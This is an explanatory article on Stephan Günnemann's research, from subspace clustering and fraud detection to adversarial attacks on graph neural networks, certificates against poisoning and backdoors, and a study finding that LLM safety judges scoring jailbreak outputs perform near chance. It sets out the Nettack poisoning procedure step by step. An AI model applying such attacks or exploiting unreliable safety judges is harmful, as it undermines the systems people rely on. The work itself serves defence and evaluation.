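# Stephan Günnemann: career and research from data mining in Aachen to reliable machine learning in Munich

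## Doctoral work at RWTH Aachen: finding groups in data with many attributes

Stephan Günnemann is a German computer scientist who works on data mining and machine learning. He heads the Data Analytics and Machine Learning group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where his main aim is to develop reliable models, which people can use safely because they know the models' errors and limits. He started with a different problem, how to find groups among objects with many attributes, which he studied for his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University. The dates below come from TUM-IAS, TUM's institute for advanced study, where he has held a fellowship.

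| Date | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | RWTH Aachen University | Doctorate in computer science |
| 2012–2015 | Carnegie Mellon University | Postdoctoral fellow, later senior researcher |
| 2015 | TUM | Head of a new Emmy Noether research group |
| Since 2016 | TUM | Professor |

### Why many attributes hide groups

Clustering means grouping similar data points without being given the groups in advance. The data usually form a table, with a row for each object and a column for each attribute. Most methods measure similarity by the distance between two rows. They square the difference in every column, add up the squares and take the square root.

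An invented example shows where this goes wrong. A shop scores six customers from 0 to 10 on how much they buy of each of four kinds of goods.

| Customer | Coffee | Tea | Books | Sports gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Customers A, B and C are at most 1.4 apart when compared only on coffee and tea, and no other pair is closer than 3.6. The three clearly form a group that buys a lot of coffee and little tea. This group is no longer visible when the distances include all four columns. A is then 6.5 from C and 8.3 from B, and its nearest neighbour is D, at 5.1. B is closest to E and C is closest to F, also at 5.1, so a program that clusters on every column would split the coffee drinkers between three pairs.

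Books and sports gear have nothing to do with the group, yet they account for most of the distance, and more irrelevant columns add to the problem. Suppose the columns hold independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two rows then typically differs from its average by 59 per cent with four columns, 12 per cent with a hundred and 4 per cent with a thousand. With so many columns, all objects are about equally far apart, so an object's nearest neighbours are barely closer to it than the rest.

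Müller, Günnemann and colleagues (2009) started from this effect in *Evaluating Clustering in Subspace Projections of High Dimensional Data* and explained why the usual remedy falls short. Principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing many columns to a few, produces one reduced space for all rows, whereas different groups may depend on different columns. Their example is gene expression, the application with which research on the problem began. The rows are genes and the columns are experimental conditions, and a gene with several functions may belong to one group under some conditions and to another under others.

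### One group, reported many times

Subspace clustering looks for groups of objects and, for each group, the few attributes on which its members are similar. A cluster is a pair (O, S), where O is a set of objects and S is a set of attributes. The number of non-empty attribute subsets that a program might have to search grows quickly, from 15 for four attributes to more than a million for twenty.

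One family of methods defines groups by density. These methods take a radius ε and a number minPoints. An object is dense if at least minPoints objects, itself included, lie within ε of it on the attributes in S. A cluster is a largest possible set of dense objects connected by steps of at most ε. With ε = 1.5 and minPoints = 3, customers A, B and C form such a cluster on coffee and tea.

The definition has a property called monotonicity, which means that objects that are dense on a set of attributes are also dense on every smaller part of that set. A program can therefore start with single attributes and, when it finds nothing on a set, skip every larger set that contains it. But monotonicity also produces redundant results. In the shop, the program also reports A, B, C and E on coffee alone, and A, B, C and D on tea alone, so one discovery appears three times. For a cluster on ten attributes,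 the program also reports clusters on 1,022 smaller sets.

### The comparison of 2009

Nobody could say with much confidence how badly this hurt the methods then in use, because researchers had mostly tested new algorithms against others of the same family, using measures of their own choice. Real data also came with no list of true clusters to check results against. Moise, Zimek and colleagues (2009), in *Subspace and projected clustering*, called a comprehensive evaluation "urgently needed". That same year, Günnemann published a comparison with Emmanuel Müller, Ira Assent and Thomas Seidl at the database conference VLDB.

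The four ran ten algorithms on 23 data sets, with about a hundred parameter settings each, and limited each run to 30 minutes. Some data sets were synthetic, with planted clusters. The others were public data with class labels, which stood in for true clusters. The algorithms came from three families. Cell-based methods cut the space into boxes and keep the boxes that hold enough objects. Density-based methods work as described above. Clustering-oriented methods fix properties of the whole result, such as the number of clusters, and look for the best result with those properties. The team had to write or rewrite the code for seven algorithms because no public implementation existed, and then put all the code, data and settings online.

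The study also tested the measures themselves, and several did poorly. Entropy, which rates how pure the reported clusters are, gives a perfect score to a program that finds one pure cluster and misses the rest. Accuracy, which rates how well a classifier can predict an object's true group from the clusters it belongs to, rose with the sheer number of clusters. A stricter measure, clustering error (CE), breaks each cluster into single cells of the data table and matches each reported cluster with at most one true cluster. The score is the number of cells in the matched overlaps divided by the number of cells that the reported or true clusters cover. On synthetic data with ten planted clusters, this score peaked when a program reported about ten.

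On a data set of 214 glass samples with nine attributes, the two measures gave very different pictures:

| Algorithm | Family | Best accuracy | Best CE score | Clusters reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIQUE | cell-based | 0.67 | 0.02 | 175 to 6,169 |
| SUBCLU | density-based | 0.65 | 0.00 | 831 to 1,648 |
| INSCY | density-based | 0.65 | 0.23 | 30 to 72 |
| PROCLUS | clustering-oriented | 0.60 | 0.13 | 26 to 29 |
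| MINECLUS | cell-based | 0.52 | 0.24 | 6 to 64 |

CLIQUE could have ranked first on accuracy alone, although it returned up to 6,169 clusters for 214 objects. The CE scores on real data also need some caution. Class labels do not show which attributes matter, so the evaluation had to treat all nine as relevant, which favours clusters that use every attribute.

Synthetic data with 5 to 75 attributes gave a clearer ranking. Cell-based methods other than CLIQUE scored between 0.6 and 0.8 throughout, and clustering-oriented ones between 0.4 and 0.7. Density-based methods reached 0.4 to 0.7 only below 20 attributes. With more attributes they exceeded the 30-minute limit, so that result reflects their speed more than their definition of a cluster. Random noise hurt almost every method, especially clustering-oriented ones, because they try to assign each object to a cluster whether it fits or not.

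MINECLUS did best in most tests, on both speed and quality. PROCLUS, ten years old by then, did surprisingly well. Müller and colleagues attributed the success of both to computing a small set of relevant clusters and avoiding most of the redundant ones. INSCY, which three of the four authors had developed with another colleague, did not perform best, and they disclosed that it was their own. The group later published its tools in Müller, Assent and colleagues, *A Framework for Evaluation and Exploration of Clustering Algorithms in Subspaces*, and reported there that the field still had few comparative studies.

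### The thesis

Redundancy became a main theme of Günnemann's dissertation, "Subspace Clustering for Complex Data". The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists it under 2012, with Seidl as adviser. Günnemann (2013), a conference paper with the same title, summarises the work. For ordinary tables of numbers, imperfect data and graphs, it proposes models whose solutions contain no redundant clusters.

Two clusters can overlap without either being redundant. The same people may form one group by what they drink and another by how they travel, and an analyst would want to see both. Günnemann therefore also developed methods that return several different groupings of the same objects, whereas ordinary clustering returns only one.

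The rule in his papers on graphs compares clusters in pairs. Each cluster gets a score for how interesting it is, and a cluster is redundant if it shares a large enough fraction of both its objects and its attributes with a higher-scoring one. The user sets the threshold for each fraction. In the shop example, a simple score is the number of customers times the number of attributes. The cluster on coffee and tea scores 3 × 2 = 6, and the one on coffee alone scores 4 × 1 = 4. The second cluster shares three of its four customers and its only attribute with the first, so it is removed if both thresholds are one half. A cluster of customers A, B and C on books would stay because it would share no attribute with the first.

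The choice of score matters because the qualities that make a cluster interesting conflict with each other. Adding an attribute to a cluster tends to reduce its number of members. Günnemann, Färber and colleagues (2013) therefore designed *GAMer*, a method for graphs, to balance the number of members, the number of attributes and the density of links between members.

### Groups in a graph: DB-CSC

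A graph, or network, is a set of objects (nodes) and the links (edges) between them. In an attributed graph, the nodes also have descriptive data, such as a person's age or the words of a scientific paper. Members of a useful group in such a graph resemble each other on some attributes and are also closely linked. Analysts who use only the attributes will group strangers with the same tastes, while those who use only the links will group friends who have nothing else in common.

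Earlier methods that used both links and attributes could find only clusters of certain shapes. A definition that requires each member to have links to most of the others, for instance, excludes a long chain of acquaintances, however alike they are. *DB-CSC* (Günnemann, Boden and Seidl, 2011) removes this limit by extending the density-based definition to graphs. Besides ε and minPoints, the method has a parameter k, the maximum number of links that may separate two neighbours.

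1. Choose a set of attributes S and start with all nodes.
2. For each node, collect its neighbours: the nodes that it can reach over at most k links, passing only through nodes still in play, and that also lie within ε of it on S.
3. Delete every node that has fewer than minPoints neighbours, counting itself.
4. Split what remains into connected pieces and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each piece until nothing changes. Each surviving piece is a cluster.
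5. Do the same for other sets of attributes, then discard the redundant clusters.

The repetition in step 4 is essential. Suppose that in the shop C is friends with A, B and F, A is also friends with D, and B is also friends with E. With coffee and tea as S, ε = 1.5, minPoints = 3 and k = 1, C passes at first because its neighborhood contains A, B and itself. A's neighborhood contains only A and C, because D buys far less coffee, and B's contains only B and C. A and B therefore drop out, along with D, E and F. On the next pass C is alone and drops out too, leaving no cluster. With k = 2, A and B reach each other through C, and all three stay. If A and B had been connected only through D, the first pass would have deleted D and broken the connection, and a program that tested each node just once would have missed this.

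This procedure is a fixed point iteration, which stops when another pass would leave the result unchanged. It must stop, since each pass either deletes or separates nodes or ends the search. The journal version, *Finding density-based subspace clusters in graphs with feature vectors* (2012), proves that the procedure is correct and works out its complexity. A cluster can have any shape or size, including long chains, because membership depends only on a node's own neighbourhood. Links may also reduce the weakness that the 2009 comparison found in density-based methods, since a program need only compare nodes a few steps apart.

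DB-CSC did well against related methods in the experiments in both versions, but its inventors ran these tests themselves. *GAMer* had a later outside test in *A Generic Framework for Interesting Subspace Cluster Detection in Multi-attributed Networks* (2017), which compared it on real networks with a new method, SG-Pursuit. In some settings, the clusters from *GAMer* had more links per member, the only measure based on links alone, but they were much smaller and their members were less similar. This test is not neutral either, because it came from the developers of the rival method, and the result depends on how one weighs links against similarity. The survey *Clustering attributed graphs* (2015) treats evaluation in this area as an open problem for much the same reason, since well-connected nodes with mixed attributes and similar nodes without links can both be good clusters, depending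 on what the user wants.

Günnemann's work from these years won three prizes. TUM-IAS lists a best paper award at the 2011 European machine learning and data mining conference, ECML PKDD, but does not name the winning paper. It was probably DB-CSC, which appeared at the conference in Athens that September. The other two prizes were for his dissertation and came in 2013, when he was already at Carnegie Mellon. They were the Dissertation Award of the German Computer Science Society and the Borchers Badge, which RWTH Aachen awards for doctoral theses.

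## Graph mining at Carnegie Mellon and the move to Munich

Günnemann worked at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2012 to 2015, first as a postdoctoral fellow and later as a senior researcher. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) gave him research fellowships in 2012 and 2013. He was also a visiting researcher at Simon Fraser University in Canada and a research scientist at Siemens's Research & Technology Center, according to TUM-IAS, which gives no dates for either position.

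He wrote many of his papers from these years with Christos Faloutsos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who studies large networks. A joint paper from 2013 still dealt with subspace clustering, the subject of Günnemann's thesis. The computer science bibliography dblp lists five conference papers he published with Faloutsos in 2014, all on networks or product ratings. Some of this work concerned faked data, such as reviews a seller had bought.

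### Spreading labels through a network

Suppose an auction site has caught a few fraudsters and wants to find the others from its records of who has traded with whom. Belief propagation, a standard method for such problems, starts from the few nodes (here, users) whose class is known and uses the links to infer the likely class of all the others.

The user has to supply a table of how strongly each class attracts each other class. Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues (2014), in *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation*, give this one for auctions:

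| | Honest partner | Accomplice as partner | Fraudster as partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accomplice | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Fraudster | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Accomplices trade with honest users to earn a good reputation and with fraudsters to help them build one, but never with each other. Fraudsters deal mostly with accomplices and cheat honest users only in the last days before the site closes their accounts.

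In belief propagation, each node repeatedly sends each neighbour a message that rates how likely each class is for that neighbour. The message takes into account the messages the sender has received from its other neighbours. A node updates its belief by multiplying its starting belief by all the messages it receives. In a network without loops, this gives the exact probabilities after a limited number of rounds. In a network with loops, a node's own message can return to it and be counted as new evidence. The beliefs may then never settle, and nobody had an exact test for whether they would.

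Gatterbauer and his three co-authors, all at Carnegie Mellon, replaced the multiplication with addition. They measured every belief and every table entry by its deviation from the neutral value 1/k, where k is the number of classes. With two classes, a belief of 0.9 becomes 0.4. For small deviations, adding gives nearly the same result as multiplying: 1.01 × 1.02 is 1.0302, and 1 + 0.01 + 0.02 is 1.03. The whole method then reduces to one equation:

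B = E + ABH − DBH²

E holds the starting beliefs and B the final ones, with a row for each node and a column for each class. A records which nodes are linked, H is the table of attractions, and D holds each node's number of links. ABH adds up the neighbours' contributions. The last term, called echo cancellation, removes the part of a node's belief that its neighbours send back to it. The paper also includes a simpler version without this term, B = E + ABH.

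Take a chain of three friends, 1–2–3, and two political parties. Friend 1 supports the first party with a probability of 90 per cent, and nothing is known about the other two. Friends share a party with weight 0.6 and differ with weight 0.4, so the entries of H are 0.1 and −0.1. In the simpler version, each person's deviation is then their starting value plus 0.2 times the sum of their friends' deviations. Starting from zero and applying this rule again and again gives the following:

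| | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass 2 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0 |
| Pass 3 | 0.416 | 0.080 | 0.016 |
| Pass 4 | 0.416 | 0.086 | 0.016 |
| Final value | 0.417 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Final value with echo cancellation | 0.399 | 0.077 | 0.015 |
| Exact value | 0.400 | 0.080 | 0.016 |

Friend 2 therefore leans towards the first party with a probability of about 58 per cent, and friend 3 with just under 52 per cent. In pass 3, friend 1's opinion comes back from friend 2 and pushes the value above 0.4. Echo cancellation corrects this error.

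Because the equations are linear, a standard theorem gives the exact condition under which the passes settle. For the simpler version, the largest eigenvalue of A (in absolute value) times that of H must be below 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain vectors, so the condition means that repeated passes shrink any error. For the chain, the product is 1.41 × 0.2, or 0.28. If friends shared a party with weight 0.9, the product would be 1.41 × 0.8, or 1.13, and the numbers would grow without limit, although ordinary belief propagation would still give the exact answer on a chain. Users can check the condition in advance and, if H fails it, scale all its entries down. Scaling changes the size of the beliefs, but in the experiments it seldom changed which class ranked first.

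The new method is also faster, because it updates one belief per node instead of a message in each direction along every link, and because it can use existing fast software for matrices. On an artificial network of 1.6 million nodes, five passes took 4 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for ordinary belief propagation. The two methods chose the same class in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, though this figure does not show how often that class was correct. Gatterbauer and colleagues argued that earlier work had already shown that belief propagation classifies well.

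Their single-pass variant is even faster. It uses each link at most once, so a node's class depends only on the nearest nodes with known labels. It gives the same answer as the linear equation when the entries of H are very small. When the site catches new fraudsters, the variant can also update its results without starting over. In the tests, this saved time as long as fewer than about half of the known labels were new.

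Later work removed two restrictions of the 2014 method, which uses the same H for every link and needs an expert to supply it. *The Linearization of Belief Propagation on Pairwise Markov Random Fields* (Gatterbauer, 2015) extended the method to networks in which different links follow different rules. *Factorized Graph Representations for Semi-Supervised Learning from Sparse Data* (2020) describes a way to learn H from a few labelled nodes. The 2020 paper also found no setting in which echo cancellation consistently improved the results, so although the term helps in the three-person chain, it seems to matter little in practice.

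### Fraud in online ratings

A shop that wants to catch fake reviews often has no known fraudsters to start from. Earlier methods looked either for bursts of ratings within a short time or for users whose ratings differ from everyone else's. *BIRDNEST* (Hooi, Shah and colleagues, 2015) combined the two. Günnemann was a co-author, along with Faloutsos and two employees of Flipkart, an online shop.

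The program needs only each user's star ratings and the time of each rating. It computes the gaps between consecutive ratings and sorts them by length into about 20 classes. Very short gaps suggest a burst, and very regular ones, such as a rating every hour, suggest a bot.

It is hard to compare users who have given few ratings with users who have given many. Alice has given five stars four times, and Bob has done so 50 times. Both have a perfect average, but Alice may have been lucky with her first purchases. BIRDNEST handles this by starting each user with some imaginary ratings, based on the behaviour of similar users. Suppose these are one rating each of one, two and three stars, three of four stars and four of five stars. The estimated share of five-star ratings is 8 out of 14 for Alice, or 57 per cent, and 54 out of 60 for Bob, or 90 per cent. The program also calculates how uncertain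 each estimate is, and Alice's is much less certain than Bob's.

An ordinary significance test would make the opposite mistake. Carol's 300 ratings differ very slightly from the average, as honest people's ratings do, but with enough ratings even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

The program calculates a suspicion score for each user, called NEST, in four steps:

1. For each rating pattern that a user might plausibly have, the program calculates its surprise, the negative logarithm of how common that pattern is among all users.
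2. It averages the surprise over all these patterns, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.
3. It does the same for the time gaps.
4. It divides each of the two averages by its standard deviation across all users, so that neither dominates, and adds them.

The team ran the program on 3.3 million Flipkart ratings by 1.1 million users, which took about two minutes on a laptop. Flipkart then investigated the 250 users with the highest scores and found that 211 of them, or 84 per cent, were involved in fraud, including all of the top 50. Most of the fraudsters either gave four or five stars to many products from one seller or gave one or two stars to a competitor's products. In a second data set, of app reviews, the user with the highest score had posted 27 nearly identical five-star reviews of one app in less than a week.

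These results are strong for the top of the list, but they do not show how many fraudsters the program missed, because nobody checked the other million users. Hooi and colleagues also did not run a rival method on the same data. They looked up three real users who resembled the ones in the example. "Bob" ranked about 800th, "Carol" 10,000th and "Alice" 189,000th. They considered Carol unsuspicious, although her rank puts her in the top 1 per cent.

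*ZooBP* (2016) applied belief propagation to data from the same shop. Günnemann, Faloutsos and three co-authors extended the linear method to networks with several types of nodes, in this case users, products and sellers, and kept the guarantee of convergence. The program processed 3.3 million links in a few seconds, up to 600 times faster than ordinary belief propagation. Of the 300 users it ranked highest, 92.3 per cent were fraudulent, compared with 84 per cent in BIRDNEST's shorter list. ZooBP also used more information, since it includes the links between users, products and sellers, while BIRDNEST scores each user on their own ratings.

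The difference between Alice and Bob also matters in networks. Ordinary belief propagation ignores how much evidence supports a belief, which can lead to odd results. In *The Power of Certainty*, Eswaran, Günnemann and Faloutsos (2017) therefore passed certainty through the network along with the labels, using the same type of statistical model as BIRDNEST.

### Removing the noise: robust spectral clustering

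In the fraud work, the researchers were looking for unusual data, but such data often get in the way of finding something else. Two 2014 papers on product ratings, which Günnemann wrote with Nikou Günnemann and Faloutsos, had treated data as a regular part plus a few corruptions and estimated both together. *Robust Spectral Clustering for Noisy Data* (Bojchevski, Matkovic and Günnemann, 2017) applied this idea to clustering.

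Spectral clustering turns a table of data into a graph by linking each object to its nearest neighbours. It then gives every object new coordinates, chosen so that linked objects lie close together, and looks for groups there. It can find groups of complicated shapes, such as two interlocking half-moons. But a few false links between two groups pull them together in the new coordinates, and the method may then merge them.

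The robust version assumes that some links are false but that these are rare. The user sets a limit on how many links the program may remove in total and how many each object must keep. The program then works as follows:

1. Calculate the new coordinates from all links.
2. Remove the links whose two ends lie farthest apart in these coordinates, up to the limits.
3. Calculate the coordinates again from the remaining links.
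4. Choose again which links to remove, from the full original set, so that a link removed by mistake can return.
5. Stop when the result no longer improves, and look for groups in the final coordinates.

The method could be circular, because the program removes links that don't fit the groups it is still trying to find. The simplest version starts removing correct links once the false ones are gone. Two more elaborate versions largely avoid this because links within a group often get a negative score, and the program never removes links with negative scores.

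The team tested how well its program could spot false links by adding 1,261 of them to an artificial graph, where they made up a tenth of all links. When the program removed up to 1,200 links, all of them were false. When a fifth of all links were false, two of the program's three versions also removed some correct ones.

On real data, the team compared the groups with the known classes, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement:

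| Data | Ordinary spectral clustering | Better of two earlier robust methods | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes, genuine or forged | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Handwritten digits (USPS) | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST, 20,000 images) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Iris flowers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Handwritten digits (pendigits) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The largest gain, 0.15, was on the banknote data and required removing at most 20 of more than 10,000 links. Elsewhere the new method was only slightly better than the earlier robust ones, and on pendigits it brought no gain. But it was much faster, taking seconds to minutes for each data set, while the two earlier methods took about one hour and three hours on the larger MNIST sample.

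The false links in the artificial graph were random. An opponent who picks the most harmful links is harder to defend against, and Günnemann's group soon began studying such attacks on neural networks for graphs.

### The group and the chair in Munich

By then Günnemann had been back in Germany for two years. In 2015 he set up a research group at TUM's Department of Informatics with money from the Emmy Noether Programme, through which the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds early-career researchers to lead their own groups. He became a professor at TUM in 2016. The Emmy Noether grant and TUM-IAS supported the work on robust spectral clustering.

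After the move, he continued to publish with Faloutsos and began working with Alfons Kemper and Thomas Neumann, two database researchers at TUM, on building data mining into database systems. The 2014 paper on belief propagation had already shown how to run its method in SQL, the standard language for databases. He also co-chaired the organisation committee of the 2017 VLDB database conference in Munich. His group's teaching also reflected the new interest in unreliable data, with a course called "Robust Data Mining Techniques" in the summer of 2017.

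In January that year, Günnemann's group received a Microsoft Azure Research Award. In August, the German Computer Science Society made him a Junior Fellow, a distinction for early-career scientists.

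## The Munich research group: testing and proving the reliability of models

In 2018 Günnemann's group moved from studying random false links to studying deliberate attacks, and began working with a newer kind of model, the graph neural network (GNN). A GNN predicts something about a node, such as the topic of a scientific paper, by combining the node's own data with that of its neighbours.

### How one link can change a prediction

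A widely used GNN has this formula:

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â X W₁) · W₂)

X is the table of attributes, with a row for each node. If the nodes are papers, each column stands for a word, with a 1 in the row of each paper that contains it. W₁ and W₂ hold the weights that the network learns from nodes whose class is known. Â records the links, including one from each node to itself, and gives less weight to those between nodes with many links. Multiplying by Â mixes each node's values with those of its neighbours. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax turns the final scores into Z, which holds the probability of each class for each node. Because the mixing happens twice, a node's prediction depends on all nodes up to two links away.

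A small invented example leaves out ReLU and uses plain averages. Paper P cites Q and R, and paper S cites T. The words of each paper give it a score, positive for "neural networks" and negative for "theory". P, Q and R score 1 each, so P still has a score of 1 after two rounds of averaging. Now someone adds a link between P and S:

| Paper | Score from its words | After one round | After two rounds |
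|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Q and R | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| S | −4 | −2.33 | −2.19 |
| T | −4 | −4 | −3.17 |

P now counts as a theory paper, although its text is unchanged. Q and R keep their class, but their scores have fallen to just over a third of their previous values.

### The attack of 2018

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented Nettack, a program that searches for such changes. They studied data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the data before the network trains on them. Trying every possible change would require retraining the network each time, so Nettack uses a simplified stand-in without ReLU, whose scores are Â²XW, much as in the example.

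1. Train the stand-in on the original graph.
2. For every link or word that the attacker could add or remove, calculate how far the change would push the target node towards a wrong class.
3. Make the most effective change that stays within the limits.
4. Repeat until the attacker has used up the permitted number of changes.
5. Train the real network on the altered graph and check the target's class.

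The limits are meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. The number of links per node must follow almost the same distribution as before, as judged by a test so strict that two samples from the same distribution would fail it 95 per cent of the time. The program may add a word to a paper only if the word often occurs together with the paper's existing words. Without this rule, it added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

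The team used two networks of scientific papers, Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110), and a network of 1,222 political blogs. In each of five runs per network, it attacked 40 nodes that the stand-in had classified correctly. The table gives the share of these targets that the real network still classified correctly after training on the altered graph:

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Political blogs |
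|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, changing only five neighbours of the target | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack, changing the target itself | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The same changes also misled two other types of model, so an attacker need not know which type the victim uses. On Cora-ML, the share of targets classified correctly fell from 84 to 17 per cent for one and from 82 to 2 per cent for the other. A direct attack still did considerable damage when Nettack had access to only a tenth of the network.

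These figures are for single targets, and predictions for the rest of the network may have been nearly as accurate as before. The attacker could make two more changes than the target had links, or about eight for an average paper in Cora-ML. Such changes barely affect the statistics of the whole graph, but someone looking at that paper's citations might well notice them.

The work won the best research paper award at KDD 2018, a leading data mining conference. In 2020 Günnemann received a Google Faculty Research Award, which he planned to use for research on GNNs. According to the Technical University of Munich, he was one of 17 recipients worldwide in machine learning and data mining, and the only one from the EU.

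### Proofs instead of defences

A defence that stops Nettack may fail against a different attack, so the group also worked on robustness certificates, proofs that no change within a stated limit can alter a prediction. In the example, P has no certificate against one added link, because the link to S changes its class, but it has one against removed links, because every paper it could still be connected to has a score of 1.

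A real graph allows far too many combinations of changes to try them all. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, solved this problem for changed attributes. They studied how far an attacker could reduce the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus that of its closest rival. Because the exact minimum is too hard to compute, they loosened the problem, for instance by letting the attacker change a fraction of a word, and calculated a lower bound on the margin. If this bound is positive, the prediction is safe. If it is negative, the program looks for an actual change that alters the prediction. At most 30 per cent of nodes remained undecided.

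They then used the same calculation during training, penalising the network whenever the worst-case margin of a node was too small. The limit in these tests was 12 changed words in total among the node and its neighbours up to two links away:

| Data | Nodes certified, ordinary training | Nodes certified, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
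| Citeseer | 17% | 76% | 67% | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 54% | 91% | 83% | 83% |
| PubMed | 15% | 63% | 86% | 86% |

The accuracy columns refer to nodes whose labels the network had not seen. Robust training barely reduced accuracy on these nodes. A certified prediction can still be wrong, and on Citeseer about a third of all predictions were.

Changes to links are harder to certify, because one new link can affect many nodes. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first certificates for such changes. The method applies to models in which a node's final score is a weighted average of the scores of all nodes. Each weight is the share of time a random walker would spend at that node if it started at the node being classified, followed links and occasionally jumped back to the start. An attacker wants to steer the walker towards nodes of another class.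 The program finds which links at each node would help the attacker most, adds or removes them, and repeats this until no change helps further.

When the limit applies only to each node separately, this procedure provably finds the worst case, so a node without a certificate is certainly vulnerable. A limit on the total number of changes makes the exact problem intractable, so the method again uses a safe bound. Far more nodes were safe when the attacker could only remove links than when they could also add them. Robust training raised the share of certified nodes by up to about 13 per cent.

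### Certificates by majority vote

Both of these methods work only for certain networks. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) presents one that works for any GNN, because it uses only the network's outputs. The program makes many randomly altered copies of the data, has the network classify the node in each and takes the most frequent class. This technique, called randomized smoothing, already existed, but the usual version changes every entry of the data with the same probability. Most possible links in a graph are absent, so this adds enough false links to ruin it. In Cora-ML, a probability of 1 per cent would add about 28 random links per node, while the average node has six real ones. The new version uses separate probabilities for deleting and adding links.

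Suppose that the program deletes each word with a probability of 60 per cent and adds each missing word with a probability of 1 per cent, and that "theory" wins 90 per cent of the votes. An attacker then deletes one word. Before the attack, this word was missing from 60 per cent of the copies, and afterwards it is missing from 99 per cent. In the worst case, every vote against "theory" came from a copy without the word. "Theory" then won 50 out of every 60 such copies, or 83.3 per cent, and all the copies with the word. Its share after the attack is therefore at least

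0.99 × 83.3% + 0.01 × 100% = 83.5%

This is still a majority, so the prediction is safe. The same reasoning covers up to three deleted words. For added words, the figure is 54.5 per cent after one and 33 per cent after two, so the certificate covers only one addition. A larger majority would allow more deletions and additions.

With these two probabilities, the average node in the experiments had a certificate for 10.0 deleted or 3.4 added words. With a single probability of 10 per cent for both, it had a certificate for 2.0 deleted or 2.0 added words. The program estimates the vote shares from a million copies, so each certificate holds with a probability of 99 per cent. Even with the better method, Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially against changed links.

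### Testing other people's defences

Meanwhile, other researchers had published dozens of defences without proofs, and most reported good results. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, a NeurIPS 2022 paper, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 of these defences into categories and tested seven, including one of Geisler's own. They chose the seven before running any experiments, usually taking the most cited defence in its category.

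Almost all the original tests had used attacks designed without the defence in mind. One defence, for example, deletes links between nodes with few attributes in common, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker who knows this will add only links that pass the filter. Another defence, SVD-GCN, replaces the table of links with a simplified version in which many false links disappear. The team estimated which links would survive the simplification and restricted the attack to those. In two of the tests on Cora-ML, this reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24 and 9 per cent.

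All seven defences were weaker than their inventors had reported, and many did worse than an ordinary GNN with no defence. The attacker in these tests knew everything about the model and the data, which a real attacker rarely does, so the defences may still be of some use. An attack can only show the maximum robustness a model could have, and a weak attack sets that maximum too high. A certificate gives a minimum that holds however clever the attacker is.

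### Certificates against data poisoning

The certificates of 2019 and 2020 cover changes made to the data after a model has been trained. They do not cover data poisoning, which the 2018 attack used. Robustness to poisoning is harder to prove because altered training data change the model itself, so a proof has to cover every model that training on such data could produce.

Lukas Gosch and Mahalakshmi Sabanayagam led the group's work on this problem, together with Debarghya Ghoshdastidar and Günnemann. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* won a best paper award at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In 2025, the same four also published certificates against false labels in the training data. A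 2026 workshop paper led by Ajinkya Mohgaonkar extends these certificates to groups of models that vote.

### Language models and their judges

Since 2024, the group has also published on the safety of language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test the refusals with adversarial attacks. The tests produce too many answers for people to read, so a second language model usually judges which ones are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how reliable these judges are. The work comes from TUM and two institutions in Montreal, and its contact author is Leo Schwinn, a member of Günnemann's group.

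The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and collected answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. They kept only answers that one judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. People rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to rate the rest. A check of 90 ratings by the hired people found 95 per cent agreement on whether an answer was harmful. The ratings measure compliance, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions would not have worked.

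According to the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of the 6,642 answers harmless, so most of StrongREJECT's alarms in this sample were false. The percentages printed next to the counts are swapped.

Four other judges then classified a selection of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, and did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The HarmBench judge was right in 45 per cent of cases for plain requests to one model and in 58 per cent for another. Agreement between judges did not help much either, as they were nearly unanimous on some types of request and still wrong.

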